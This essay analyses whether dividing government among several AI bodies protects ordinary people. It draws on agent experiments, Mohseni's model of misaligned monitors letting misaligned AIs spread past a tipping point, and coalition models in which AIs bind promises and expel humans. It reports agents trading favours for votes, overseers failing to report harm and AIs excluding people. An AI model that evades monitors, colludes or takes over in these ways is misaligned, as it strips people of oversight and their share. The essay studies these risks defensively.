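Review is the closest match to an audit body, and it was unreliable even when the reviewers had instructions to look for danger. Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and had the power to fix any part of it. The specification probably helped by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or found harm.

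A similar change helped in ten consulting assignments, ranging from waste management to evading sanctions. The researchers gave teams an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the whole team. Opus 4.1 teams with such a lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

Because these teams were cooperative and no member was trying to hide anything, the experiments are better evidence about joint disregard than about collusion. In the winter power shortage, each of the four bodies does its own job correctly and none is responsible for whether homes are warm. Agents in the experiments behaved much the same way when they stayed within their assigned tasks.

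Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when two agents make a decision, responsibility stays undivided only if one of them decides alone. With more than two, the agents must elect one agent to decide alone to keep it undivided. Their proof concerns who can be blamed for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues measured what agents actually did, so the proof doesn't predict the experiment. But both results support giving one agent authority over the outcome, which power-sharing is meant to avoid.

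A software team can accept a safety lead who can change any file, but an audit body that could change any rule, payment or ruling would itself be a takeover risk. A safer version would make one body responsible for finding harm to residents and reporting it, and leave the remedy to others. The experiments didn't test this directly. The closest they came was requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, and that reporting was unreliable.

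### Critics that miss the same flaws

Drexler's argument for using many critics depends on their failing independently. If each critic catches 45% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, ten critics together miss only about 0.3%. But suppose none of them can detect 10% of flaws, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and each catches half of the rest. Each critic still catches 45%, but ten together miss about 10%, and adding more critics, even a thousand, would not reduce that below 10%.

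McCluskey's doubt that the errors of many AIs would cancel out applies here too. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident used AI analysts that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help review the records of OpenAI's agents. MINT Research reports that these analysts repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. This shows that AI reviewers can be unreliable, but not that these analysts erred because they resembled the agents they were reviewing. Another developer's model might have done no better with the same records.

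The reviewers in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model as the coders, so a shared blind spot may partly explain why review failed. But a single agent running that model often noticed the harm, which makes diffusion of responsibility the better explanation for this failure.

Using a different developer for each of the four bodies would help only if their systems make different mistakes. Testing each system alone can't show this, because each could score 45% whether they miss the same flaws or different ones. Testers would have to give all the systems the same set of known flaws and count how many all of them missed.

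### When misaligned monitors take over

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the mix of systems that do the monitoring can change over time. Mohseni models this with two kinds of AI. An aligned AI leaves people a share x_a of its resources and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned AI leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Each kind of AI grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned AIs therefore spread if their expected penalty is smaller than what aligned AIs give to people:

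σq < x_a

Suppose aligned AIs leave people a tenth of their resources, so x_a = 0.1, and a misaligned AI loses half its resources when caught, so σ = 0.5. Monitors must then catch misaligned AIs more than 20% of the time to stop them from spreading.

This assumes that q stays the same however many AIs are misaligned, as it might if the monitors came from outside the population. Suppose instead that they come from within it, and that misaligned monitors never report anyone. Let z be the misaligned share of the population, and q₀ the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. The chance of detection is then q₀(1 − z). Misaligned AIs neither grow nor shrink when the expected penalty, σq₀(1 − z), equals x_a. Solving for z gives the tipping point:

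z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

Misaligned AIs die out if their share is below this point and take over if it is above.

| Detection when all monitors are aligned (q₀) | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 0% |

In a population where 40% of the AIs are misaligned, if q₀ is 80%, monitors catch 48% of the misaligned AIs and the expected penalty is 24%. Misaligned AIs keep 76% of their resources while aligned ones keep 90%, so the misaligned share falls. If AIs become harder to inspect and q₀ drops to 30%, monitors catch only 18%, the expected penalty is 9%, and misaligned AIs keep 91%. Their share then grows, even though the population started with the same mix of AIs.

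Treating people better also makes the population easier to take over. If aligned AIs left people 30% of their resources instead of 10%, a misaligned AI would gain more by keeping everything, so the tipping point at a q₀ of 80% would fall from 75% to 25%.

Mohseni also simulated a population on a path where AIs grow steadily more capable and independent, and detection gets worse as they do. At the start, 80% of the AIs had an alignment of at least 0.99, and only those acted as monitors. When the mix of AIs was fixed, people's average living standard fell below its pre-AI level 75% of the way along the path. When AIs that kept more could spread, this happened earlier, at 68%, 49% or 29% of the way, depending on how fast they spread.

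The experiments suggest that q₀ could be low even if monitors can spot misconduct. A monitor with no hostile aims might still protect an AI it has worked with, or leave the problem to others. But the assumption that misaligned monitors never report anyone may be too pessimistic. A misaligned AI could gain from exposing a rival, as Drexler would expect if their objectives conflict. If misaligned monitors report half as often as aligned ones, the tipping point at a q₀ of 30% rises from 33% to 67%, and at a q₀ of 80% there is no tipping point, because the share of misaligned AIs falls whatever its size.

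The formula describes a large population and applies only loosely to four bodies. If q₀ is 30%, one misaligned body out of four (25%) would be below the tipping point and two (50%) would be above it, so a single bad update could decide the outcome.

### Who receives the report

Mohseni's model assumes that an AI loses resources whenever monitors catch it. In a government, someone has to impose that loss. Suppose outside monitors catch and report 80% of misaligned AIs, but whoever receives the reports acts on only some of them. With the same values as before, misaligned AIs will spread unless the recipients act on more than a quarter of the reports.

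The other bodies would have their own reasons to act on a report of a takeover, but they would have to give up electricity to act on a report of cold homes. The manager in the sepsis experiment had a milder conflict of this kind, because it received the coders' concerns but was also responsible for meeting the cost target. Requiring coders to report to it didn't reliably make the program safer.

Whether an overseer reports a problem also depends on what it is assigned to look for. In the power shortage, the audit body would have something to report only if its task were to find cold homes rather than breaches of the electricity rule. It would be more likely to report cold homes if it alone were responsible for finding them, were rewarded for doing so, and had little shared history with the executive body. Several such auditors would be better than one if they made different mistakes.

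Even then, the tenant benefits only if the report reaches someone who is willing and able to act for her. Drexler's overseers report to people who choose the plans and can change them. In the four-body country, residents could read the audit body's findings but couldn't dismiss the executive body or repeal the rule. The engineers who maintain the grid might still refuse to work until the homes were warm. A published report therefore helps residents more while some people have leverage and are willing to use it for others.

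## Whether a balance among strong parties protects weak ones

People with very little leverage might still be safe if strong AIs need them to keep one another in balance. In politics, small parties sometimes survive because a larger party takes them in as protection against its own partner. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents a model of ruling groups in which this can happen. In the model, contracts can't be enforced, and any group that takes power may later turn on its own members. Four AI bodies with nobody above them would be in much the same position.

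### Which coalition rules

Each party i has an amount of power γ_i. This could stand for guns or votes or, in the case of AIs, control of computing and infrastructure. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Coalition Y wins within a larger group X if

γ_Y > αγ_X

where α is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Under majority rule α is 1/2, so a coalition wins if it has more than half of the group's power. A winning coalition can expel everyone else, and the parties it expels never return. Its members divide everything in proportion to their power, so member i of coalition X receives γ_i/γ_X. They can't commit to any other division, or promise not to expel one another later.

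A ruling coalition must therefore win within the whole society and be self-enforcing. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition inside it both wins within it and is itself self-enforcing. Because this definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first. A party on its own is always self-enforcing. Under majority rule, a pair is self-enforcing only if its members are equally powerful. Otherwise the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker one. From this we can work out which trios are self-enforcing, then which groups of four, and so on.

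If several coalitions meet both conditions, the one with the least total power rules. Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, because each holds more than half the power, and the shared members get a larger share in the coalition with less total power. Acemoglu and colleagues derived the same result from a short list of axioms, from a game in which parties propose coalitions and vote on them, and from cooperative game theory. As long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power, only one coalition can end up ruling.

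### Three AIs and a small human party

Suppose three AIs, AI-5, AI-6 and AI-8, have powers of 5, 6 and 8, and winning takes a majority of the total power. None of them can win alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses, so all three stay in power. This is roughly the balance that defenders of rival AIs hope for.

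If people join as a fourth party and act together, pairs of AIs still win but are not self-enforcing. People plus one AI are too weak to win, so the coalitions of three decide the outcome.

| Coalition | If people have 0.5 | If people have 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, AI-5, AI-6 | Unstable: AI-6 outweighs the others, 6 to 5.5 | Stable: AI-6 is outweighed, 6 to 6.5. Total power 12.5 |
| People, AI-5, AI-8 | Unstable: AI-8 outweighs the others, 8 to 5.5 | Unstable: 8 to 6.5 |
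| People, AI-6, AI-8 | Unstable: 8 to 6.5 | Unstable: 8 to 7.5 |
| AI-5, AI-6, AI-8 | Stable: 8 to 11. Total power 19 | Stable: 8 to 11. Total power 19 |

When people have a power of 0.5, the three AIs form the only stable winning coalition and divide everything among themselves, leaving people with nothing. A coalition of all four parties can't last, because the three AIs can expel people without endangering one another.

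With a power of 1.5, people are part of the winning coalition. Two coalitions are now stable and strong enough to win, and the one with less total power forms. It consists of people, AI-5 and AI-6, and excludes AI-8, the strongest party. People receive 1.5/12.5, or 12% of everything, while AI-5 gets 40% and AI-6 gets 48%. Both AIs do better than they would in a coalition with AI-8, where they would get 26% and 32%.

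Neither AI in this example cares about people. AI-6 would rather rule with AI-5 alone, but AI-5 won't agree because AI-6 could then expel it. If people are in the coalition, they and AI-5 together outweigh AI-6. People get their 12% because their presence protects AI-5 from AI-6.

Here a weak party is safe because a stronger one would be in danger without it. This differs from Mohseni's bargaining model, in which people's leverage depends on what they can produce or destroy.

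### How easily the protection ends

In this example, people need a power of more than 1, the gap between AI-5 and AI-6, to receive a share. Just above that point they receive about 8% of everything, and just below it they receive nothing. A party that has been comfortable for years could therefore lose its whole share after a small change in power, with little sign of the risk in the size of that share beforehand.

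People can be shut out even if their own power doesn't fall. Suppose all three AIs double in power, to 10, 12 and 16, while people stay at 1.5. The AIs are as well balanced as before, but the gap between the two weaker ones is now 2, more than the 1.5 that people can add. People can no longer protect the weakest AI from its partner, so the three AIs rule without them. If the AIs keep growing in proportion to one another, people's power would have to grow at the same rate for them to stay useful.

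Making the AIs more equal helps people only up to a point. The smaller the gap in power between AI-5 and AI-6, the less power people need to make up the difference. But if the two were exactly equal, neither could expel the other, and they could safely rule as a pair. Brin's proposal for many AIs of roughly equal strength might therefore protect people or exclude them, depending on how close to equal the AIs are.

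A stricter voting rule can also backfire. Suppose expelling anyone takes more than 60% of the power instead of more than half. AI-8 has only 57% of the power that it and AI-6 hold between them, so it could not expel AI-6 if only the two of them remained. Together they have 68% of all the power and can expel both AI-5 and people. Acemoglu and colleagues note more generally that a higher threshold can make small coalitions stable and so destroy larger ones. In this example, the stricter rule protects AI-6 from AI-8 and so removes its need for a human ally, although constitution writers usually see supermajority rules as protection for minorities.

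The argument has two further weak points. It assumes that the AIs look ahead. If AI-5 didn't, it might accept AI-6's offer to rule as a pair, and people would be gone before AI-5 realized its mistake. The argument also assumes that people act as one party, but Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group as a single player only if it has solved its own problems of collective action. If the engineers who maintain the grid hold all 1.5 units, the AIs need the engineers, and the tenant is safe only if the engineers insist on it.

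The number of parties also matters. Under majority rule, a coalition of nearly equal members is self-enforcing only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 or, in general, 2^k − 1 members. Four nearly equal AI bodies would therefore not last as a group of four, because three could expel the fourth and remain stable. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly conclude that three-person juntas (small groups that rule a country jointly) should be more common than two-person ones.

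*The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a later survey by two of the model's authors (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), uses the model to describe the struggle after Stalin's death. It gives five Soviet leaders powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with Stalin at 20 and Beria, his security chief, at 10. All five form a stable coalition. Without Stalin, the other four do not, and the three weakest, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin, remove Beria. In the model, Stalin's presence had protected Beria, even though Stalin was the most dangerous of the five.

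The example fits what happened in 1953, but its numbers were chosen to illustrate the model, so it is not a test. It fits later events less well. Under the model, the remaining trio should have been stable, but by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed the other two aside. The model treats each party's power as fixed, while real rulers use their offices to gain more. AIs that control budgets, data centres or their own training could do the same.

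### When the AIs can bind themselves

The argument so far assumes that the AIs can't make binding promises. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this assumption natural in politics, because whoever holds power later can ignore what earlier rulers agreed. It is much less obviously true of AIs, which might make promises binding by reading one another's code, training a joint successor or handing decisions to a program that none of them can change.

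Suppose people have 1.5 units again, but AI-5 and AI-6 can now bind themselves never to expel each other. Together they hold a majority, 11 of the 20.5 units. If they rule alone and share in proportion to their power, AI-5 gets 45% instead of 40%, and AI-6 gets 55% instead of 48%. Both gain, so they expel people along with AI-8. AI-5 no longer needs to keep people in as insurance against being expelled by AI-6, because AI-6's promise already protects it.

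People can't save themselves by offering a better deal, even if every party can make binding promises and agree on any division it likes. Any two AIs have a majority without people, while people and a single AI together fall short of a majority. Adding people never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so nobody has a reason to offer them anything for their support. People would need a power of more than 3 before an alliance with AI-8 could win. Without binding promises, a power of just over 1 was enough.

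The ability to make binding promises usually helps parties avoid conflict, but it can also ruin the weakest of them. Such promises make AIs less dangerous to one another, and that danger was what protected people. Proposals to make AIs more trustworthy to one another could therefore harm people, unless they also make the AIs' promises to people binding.

An experiment supports part of this reasoning. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) had groups of four people form coalitions to win a prize. One player had more votes than any other, but not a majority. In one version, players made a single binding agreement on both the coalition and the division of the prize. In another, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and the division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes.

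Suppose the three weak players have 2 votes each. If the strong player has 3 votes and teams up with one of them, it holds 60% of the pair's votes and still needs its partner's consent to divide the prize. If it has 5 votes, it holds 71% and can keep the whole prize. A weak player who expects this should prefer to join the other two weak players and can then expect a third of the prize.

The results broadly followed this logic. With binding agreements, extra votes didn't significantly change the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition. When players divided the prize later, a player who was too strong was left out significantly more often and earned less on average. Letting players say in advance how they intended to divide the prize didn't solve the problem, apparently because the weak players saw that these statements weren't binding.

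The experiment therefore supports the claim that weak parties avoid a partner who could later take everything, and that binding agreements remove this fear. It is weaker evidence about people under AI rule, because its weak players were equals who could win without the strong one, whereas people in the example above can't win even if they ally with one of the AIs.

### What makes a promise to a weak party hold

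Binding promises could also protect people, if the AIs made them to people and something forced the AIs to keep them. Research on dictatorships is useful here because dictators also make promises that no independent court will enforce. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that many arrangements described as power-sharing don't share power. A ruler who hands out money or jobs, the spoils of office, has shared power only if the deal also means that taking them back would hurt him.

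Their clearest example of the difference is Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens receive well-paid government jobs and in return don't organise politically. The jobs don't give citizens a way to stop the ruler from ending this arrangement, just as the tenant couldn't stop the four bodies from ending her allowance.

Meng and colleagues describe two ways to make rulers suffer consequences for breaking a promise. One is through institutions, such as a legislature that controls part of the budget or a court that can rule against the government. This works only if rulers would also suffer consequences for ignoring the institution. They point to the American South, where one party ruled for decades by suppressing votes but still had to obey the US Supreme Court when it struck down whites-only primary elections in 1944, because the court had the federal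 government behind it. A ruler with nobody above him can close the legislature or fill the court with loyalists, so institutions do little to make his promises believable, even though people need them most under such a ruler.

The other way is through force. A ruler may let a rival run the defence ministry, or let former rebels keep their weapons. Sharing power this way makes his promises believable, because his rivals can punish him for breaking them, but it could also help them overthrow him.

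They conclude that a self-interested ruler shares power only under three conditions. The other party must be able to credibly threaten to punish him if he refuses, and must be willing to leave him alone if he agrees. He must also prefer the deal, with its limits and lost income, to taking his chances. Some rulers refuse a deal that would keep them in office because they would rather rule without limits for a few years and risk being overthrown.

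A party can punish a ruler without violence by withholding something the ruler needs. Medieval kings gave merchants seats in parliament in return for being able to tax trade, partly because merchants could hide or move their wealth. Meng and colleagues also cite a finding that courts in China work better in regions where foreign investors dominate, since those investors can leave. The engineers who maintain the grid could bargain in the same way, but the tenant could not.

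Some evidence suggests that weak groups do get a share of power. Egorov and Sonin cite research showing that ruling coalitions in Africa are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This counts against the view that the strongest faction always takes everything. But groups left out of an African government can often rebel, and Meng and colleagues cite work suggesting that large groups living near the capital are best placed to do so. Small, distant groups pose less of a threat. The evidence therefore suggests that rulers include groups that could hurt them, but it is little guide to how they treat groups too weak to do so.

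Meng and colleagues review a model by Fearon and Francois that closely resembles the situation of people who hand government over to AIs. In the model, an elite gives power to the public under a constitution that protects the elite's privileges. The public respects the constitution as long as the elite could still stage a coup. After a long time out of office, the elite loses its influence over the army and can no longer credibly threaten a coup, so the public can rewrite the constitution. An elite that expects this may refuse to give up power at all.

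People would be the elite in this comparison. They could write a constitution that guarantees every home heat and every resident a vote, and AIs might follow it for as long as people could take back control. Years of good behaviour during that period would be poor evidence of how the AIs would behave afterwards. Meng and colleagues point out that when a deal is stable, it is very hard to tell whether the parties follow it out of habit or because of a threat that nobody has had to carry out. They leave open whether and how rules that began with a threat can later hold without one. If that can happen with AIs, the prospects for people are much better than these models suggest.

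### How Poland's neighbours kept their balance

Russia, Prussia and Austria, three strong states that distrusted one another, surrounded the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in the eighteenth century. Between them, they took all of its territory in three partitions, in 1772, 1793 and 1795, though a Pole in 1770 might reasonably have hoped that each would stop the others from taking the country.

The first partition of Poland began as a way to keep the peace. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed by how much Russia might gain. Frederick II of Prussia was allied with Russia and didn't want to be drawn into a war with Austria. He promoted a plan for all three to take land from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, so that none would fall behind. The Commonwealth lost nearly a third of its territory and about a third of its people. Its parliament approved the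 loss in 1773 with foreign troops in the capital.

Poland was weak partly because its neighbours wanted it weak. Any single member of its parliament could block legislation, and Russia and Prussia had agreed in 1764 to preserve that system. Polish reformers abolished the veto in 1791 and planned a much larger army, and Russia responded by invading the next year. Prussia had signed a treaty in 1790 promising to defend Poland, but it refused to help and in 1793 joined Russia in the second partition. Austria got no land in that partition but took part in the third.

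The partitions of Poland are close to the example in which people have a power of 0.5. None of the three powers could easily defeat the other two together, and Poland was too weak to be worth much as an ally against any of them, so they could remove Poland without one of them becoming the next victim. The partitions are also a real case similar to Ruthenis's story of two industrial nations that cheat a tribe together.

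The partitioning powers didn't need much trust in one another, either. Each sent its army into the part it wanted and held it. Poland, by contrast, couldn't punish Prussia for breaking its promise. Prussia lost almost nothing by breaking it and gained a province, as Meng and colleagues would expect.

### How Belgium's neighbours protected it

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. It was small, and its stronger neighbours might have divided it among themselves. Talleyrand, the French ambassador in London, suggested this, but Britain opposed it. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia signed a treaty that recognised Belgium as independent and permanently neutral.

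Rivalry among the five powers then worked roughly as defenders of checks among AIs hope rivalry among AIs would. It had already worked once before the treaty. When the Dutch invaded Belgium in 1831, a French army drove them out, and Britain then pressed the French to go home. In 1866 a French diplomat gave Prussia a secret draft agreement under which France would take Belgium with Prussian help. The Prussian leader Bismarck kept the document and had it published in *The Times* in 1870, after war with France had begun, to turn British opinion against the French.

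Britain responded by signing separate treaties with France and Prussia. If either army entered Belgium, Britain would join the other side in defending Belgium. Whichever country broke the promise would have had to fight Britain too, and both kept out.

The protection had limits even while it lasted. The powers settled Belgium's borders largely without consulting it, and in 1839 it had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg. In August 1914 Germany invaded despite the guarantee, because its war plan depended on reaching France quickly through Belgium. Britain declared war the same day, though it had other reasons to fight as well. Belgium regained its independence in 1918, after Germany had occupied most of the country for four years. Even if a guarantee means that an attacker will lose more, a strong party may therefore still attack if it decides that the gain is worth the loss.

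### Why the two cases ended differently

Britain's position explains more of the difference than Belgium's own strength, since Belgium was not much better able to defend itself than Poland. Britain wanted no Belgian territory but was determined to keep any rival from controlling the coast opposite England, and it had the navy and the money to act on this. Poland had no such protector. France, its traditional friend, was far away and by the 1790s was fighting its own war against Austria and Prussia.

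A weak state's safety also depended partly on how easily strong states could divide its land. Each of Poland's neighbours could take a piece next to its own border, and they could adjust the pieces to keep the three in balance. Belgium was harder to divide safely, because its ports and its position between France and Germany were worth most to a state that held them all.

Suppose residents with no power live on a site that would add 3.5 units to the power of whichever of the three AIs took it. If AI-8 took the whole site, it would have 11.5 units against 11 for the other two and could expel them both. AI-5 and AI-6 therefore have a strong reason to keep AI-8 out, and the residents benefit, as the Belgians did. But if the AIs can split the site in proportion to their power, they end up with about 5.9, 7.1 and 9.5 units. The residents then lose everything, even though the balance among the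 AIs has not changed. Egorov and Sonin's version of the model assumes a similar split, in which the remaining parties take over an expelled party's power in proportion to their own.

AIs could probably divide most of what they would want from people easily. In the winter power shortage, the four bodies could share out the homes' electricity without giving any of them an advantage, so the tenant's position is closer to Poland's than to Belgium's. A single chip factory that could make one body dominant would be more like the Belgian coast, but the other bodies would have a reason to protect only the factory, not the people who live around it. Belgians gained from the great powers' rivalry because the powers kept one another out by leaving Belgians in charge, whereas AIs could prevent any one of them from taking over a factory by running it jointly.

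## What separation of powers and oversight bodies need in order to serve the public

Belgium's independence depended on stronger neighbours that had their own reasons to protect it, and Belgians could do little when those reasons changed. Constitutional government tries to give ordinary people steadier protection. Its offices restrain one another, and voters can dismiss many of the people who hold them. Political economists have worked out in some detail why this combination helps voters and how it fails, so we can ask which of its conditions AI bodies would meet.

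### Why two bodies can serve voters better than one

No constitution can foresee every situation, so officials always have some room to abuse their power. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* that elections are the main way to discipline officials but aren't enough. Dividing power between an executive and a legislature also helps, provided their interests conflict and neither can make policy without the other. In their work on why voters dismantle checks, Acemoglu and colleagues describe a version in which one body decides on taxes and the other on spending.

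Suppose a government can collect at most 100 units in tax, and the services that residents want cost 30. A single body holds all the power, and winning the next election is worth 80 to it. It could take all 100 now and lose the election. For holding back to be worth as much, voters have to let it keep 20 and re-elect it, because 20 plus 80 equals 100. Residents then pay 50 in tax for services that cost 30.

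Now suppose the executive sets the total tax, the legislature decides how to spend it, and re-election is worth 40 to each. Voters re-elect both only if the tax is 30 and all of it pays for services. The executive gains nothing by raising more, because the legislature would control the extra money. The legislature could take the 30, but it would lose an office worth 40. Residents therefore get their services for 30.

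Collusion removes the whole benefit of separating powers. If the executive raises 100 and the legislature hands half of it to the executive, each gets 50, which is more than its office is worth. To prevent this, voters have to let each body keep 10, so residents again pay 50 for services that cost 30.

Elections and joint control over taxing and spending matter just as much. Without an election, the legislature could keep everything the executive raised and wouldn't need to collude. If either body could tax and spend alone, it could take 100 while risking an office worth only 40, so residents would be worse off than under a single body.

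Persson and colleagues add that separation of powers can help voters get information from officials. In their example, an executive that can't keep any surplus has no reason to exaggerate what services cost.

The four AI bodies meet some of these conditions. The executive body can't spend without a rule from the drafting body, so the two must agree. The four have conflicting interests over who holds which powers, but in the winter power shortage they all have an interest in the same electricity, and none of them can be voted out.

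An election would discipline an AI body only if the AI or its developer wanted to keep the office. A developer with a yearly contract probably would. An AI that doesn't mind being replaced is safer in one respect, because it has no reason to resist dismissal, but the threat of dismissal also won't improve its behaviour.

Making an office more valuable can also encourage deals for votes. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five AI agents that decided how much to pay into a shared pool. In some versions, the group elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. Only agents running on Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes when the job was unpaid, but agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also did so when it came with a salary. Agents running on GPT-4o made no offers in either case. However, the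 two sides carried out only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish.

### When one party holds both branches

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American politics soon stopped working this way. Politicians came to compete mainly as members of parties, and a legislator may gain more when her party's president succeeds than when the legislature gets stronger. The branches therefore check each other when different parties control them, and largely stop when one party controls both. In the budget example, if one party controlled both bodies, they would still have to agree, but their interests would no longer conflict.

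Some countries give oversight powers to the opposition as well as to the branches of government. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. In Britain, an opposition member chairs the parliamentary committee that examines public spending.

Parties hold their members together partly by controlling nominations and money, so a company that can retrain several of the bodies may be a closer AI counterpart to a shared party than a shared model is. Bodies that answer to one company might not oppose each other even if they ran on different models. A shared model is also a risk, because the audit and executive bodies might then have the same goals and miss the same problems, but two copies could still oppose each other if rival organisations controlled them. Having four developers gives the four-body country some protection, which it would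 lose if one of them bought the others.

Seyedin and colleagues found a pattern among AI agents that looks like the same-party failure. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model kept their first elected manager in all 27 later elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. They conclude that governance needs a variety of models.

The evidence for this is thin. If both kinds of group were equally likely to replace a manager, all four changes would still occur in the mixed groups about one time in six. Managers stayed in the job because the agents usually split their votes among several challengers, leaving the manager with the largest share, and not because the agents were loyal. The agents knew one another only by number, and in a separate test, telling them which model each player ran on made no difference. The four changes also only moved the job between Claude and Grok.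 A runoff between the top two candidates might do more than a greater variety of models.

### When checks make officials cheap to buy

Checks can also harm voters when they work as intended. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a poor majority elects a president who wants to tax the rich and give the money to the poor, but also wants to keep some for himself. He does both if there are no checks, while under checks he still sets taxes and payments but can't keep any of the money.

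Suppose an unchecked president keeps 20 units of the tax revenue and values the payments to the poor as much as 5 units for himself. Rich people who want him to abolish the tax would have to offer him more than 25. A president under checks keeps nothing, so they would have to offer him only a little more than 5. If abolishing the tax is worth 15 to them, they will bribe the checked president but not the unchecked one. Poor voters may then prefer a president who takes some of their money to one whom the rich can bribe. When bribery is unlikely, they prefer checks. The result also holds when one branch sets taxes and another decides on spending, as in the earlier example.

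Acemoglu and colleagues use the model to explain why Latin American voters have approved stronger presidents. New constitutions that gave the president more power won 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. These results fit the model but don't prove it, because many voters may simply have liked the sitting president.

An AI audit body with a tight, fixed computing budget would be in a similar position to the checked president. If it wanted more computing power, a data centre owner could offer it a little extra in return for a softer report. If its budget were generous, the owner would have to offer more.

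Whoever writes the briefing that an AI official reads before a vote may be able to influence that vote without paying a bribe. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, asked AI agents to vote on a law that would remove one member of a group that lives off fish from a shared lake. When the lake could no longer feed everyone and the law would remove the voter, 91% approved it after reading a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest.

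### What an independent overseer rests on

Many countries also have oversight bodies outside the main branches of government. An auditor examines government spending, and an ombudsman investigates complaints from people who say officials have treated them badly. An ombudsman could be especially useful to the tenant, because her complaint would start an investigation even if the four bodies had no dispute with one another.

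Oversight bodies need protection from the officials they investigate. Britain's chief auditor serves a single ten-year term and so doesn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Only a vote of both houses of Parliament can remove the auditor. In *The New Separation of Powers* (2000), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes an integrity branch of government to look for corruption. He would guarantee its members secure careers and high salaries, which make officials more expensive to bribe. He would also give the branch a fixed minimum share of government revenue so that politicians couldn't punish it by cutting its budget.

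Even a well-protected overseer needs someone to act on its findings. In 2014 South Africa's Public Protector, a constitutional ombudsman, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home. She told him to repay part of the money. He didn't, and parliament, where his party had a majority, cleared him. Opposition parties then took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2016 that he had to comply, and he repaid about 7.8 million rand. The ombudsman's finding took effect because opposition parties had the right to sue and the president obeyed the court.

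A fixed term would protect an AI auditor's independence much less than a human auditor's, because an update could change the AI's judgement overnight without anyone formally dismissing it. The AI's independence would therefore depend mostly on who can retrain it, and also on who supplies its data and computing power.

AI-run government could have an advantage over human government because it could check many actions before they take effect. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes putting a verifier between AI agents' decisions and the equipment that carries them out. The verifier would be a digital twin, a constantly updated computer model of a building or a network. It would test each command against rules that are deliberately hard to amend, and block commands that failed. Ghoroghi intends this partly to protect people who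 take no part in the agents' bargaining.

In the power shortage, a rule that no home may fall below a certain temperature could then hold even if the court and the audit body preferred to keep the electricity. This protects against joint disregard better than another watchdog would, because it doesn't depend on anyone taking the tenant's side during the shortage. Whoever writes the rule must still take the tenant's side, and the four bodies must be unable to repeal the rule or bypass the verifier. Ghoroghi accepts that the verifier could be wrong, since sensors drift and models contain errors. He leaves open who would audit it and what people could do when it wrongly allows or blocks something. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it on a government.

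### How AgentCity divides power

AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang's design in which agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate, develops the constitutional comparison in more detail than most. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal for a new rule. The agents take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds, and rank all the competing proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution before another agent turns it into a smart contract, and a final check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

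Agents then bid for the work described in the contract. By default, quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. An agent has to lock in a record of its work before anyone evaluates it, so it can't alter the record afterwards. If an agent's behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern, the software freezes the task and alerts the human judges.

The judges are a panel of at least five people. They can freeze an agent, order penalties against its owner, and amend the constitution. Only humans can change the foundational contracts, which set the purpose of the economy, its absolute limits and the division into branches. In the current design, agents also can't change the procedure for making rules. AgentCity gives people a clearer role than an earlier version, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, which sent disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs through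 code on a blockchain.

AgentCity meets more of the conditions for useful separation than the four-body country does. No branch can do another's job, and people outside the agents' legislature can penalise those who break the rules. One weak point is its reliance on four agents to check identities, run debates, gather evidence and write the contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume for now that these agents are trustworthy, but Rehm's experiment suggests that an agent that controls the evidence or the wording could influence many votes.

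### Reasonable owners and people who own no agent

Two groups of people have recognised roles in AgentCity. Funders provide money and define what the economy is for, and owners provide agents and put down deposits they can lose. Each agent has one vote, so someone who owns ten agents has ten votes.

Ruan and Zhang rely on most owners being reasonable. They acknowledge that a hostile majority could take over the rule-making, and that no defence would remain if it had also corrupted the judges. But the tenant could lose out even if every owner is reasonable.

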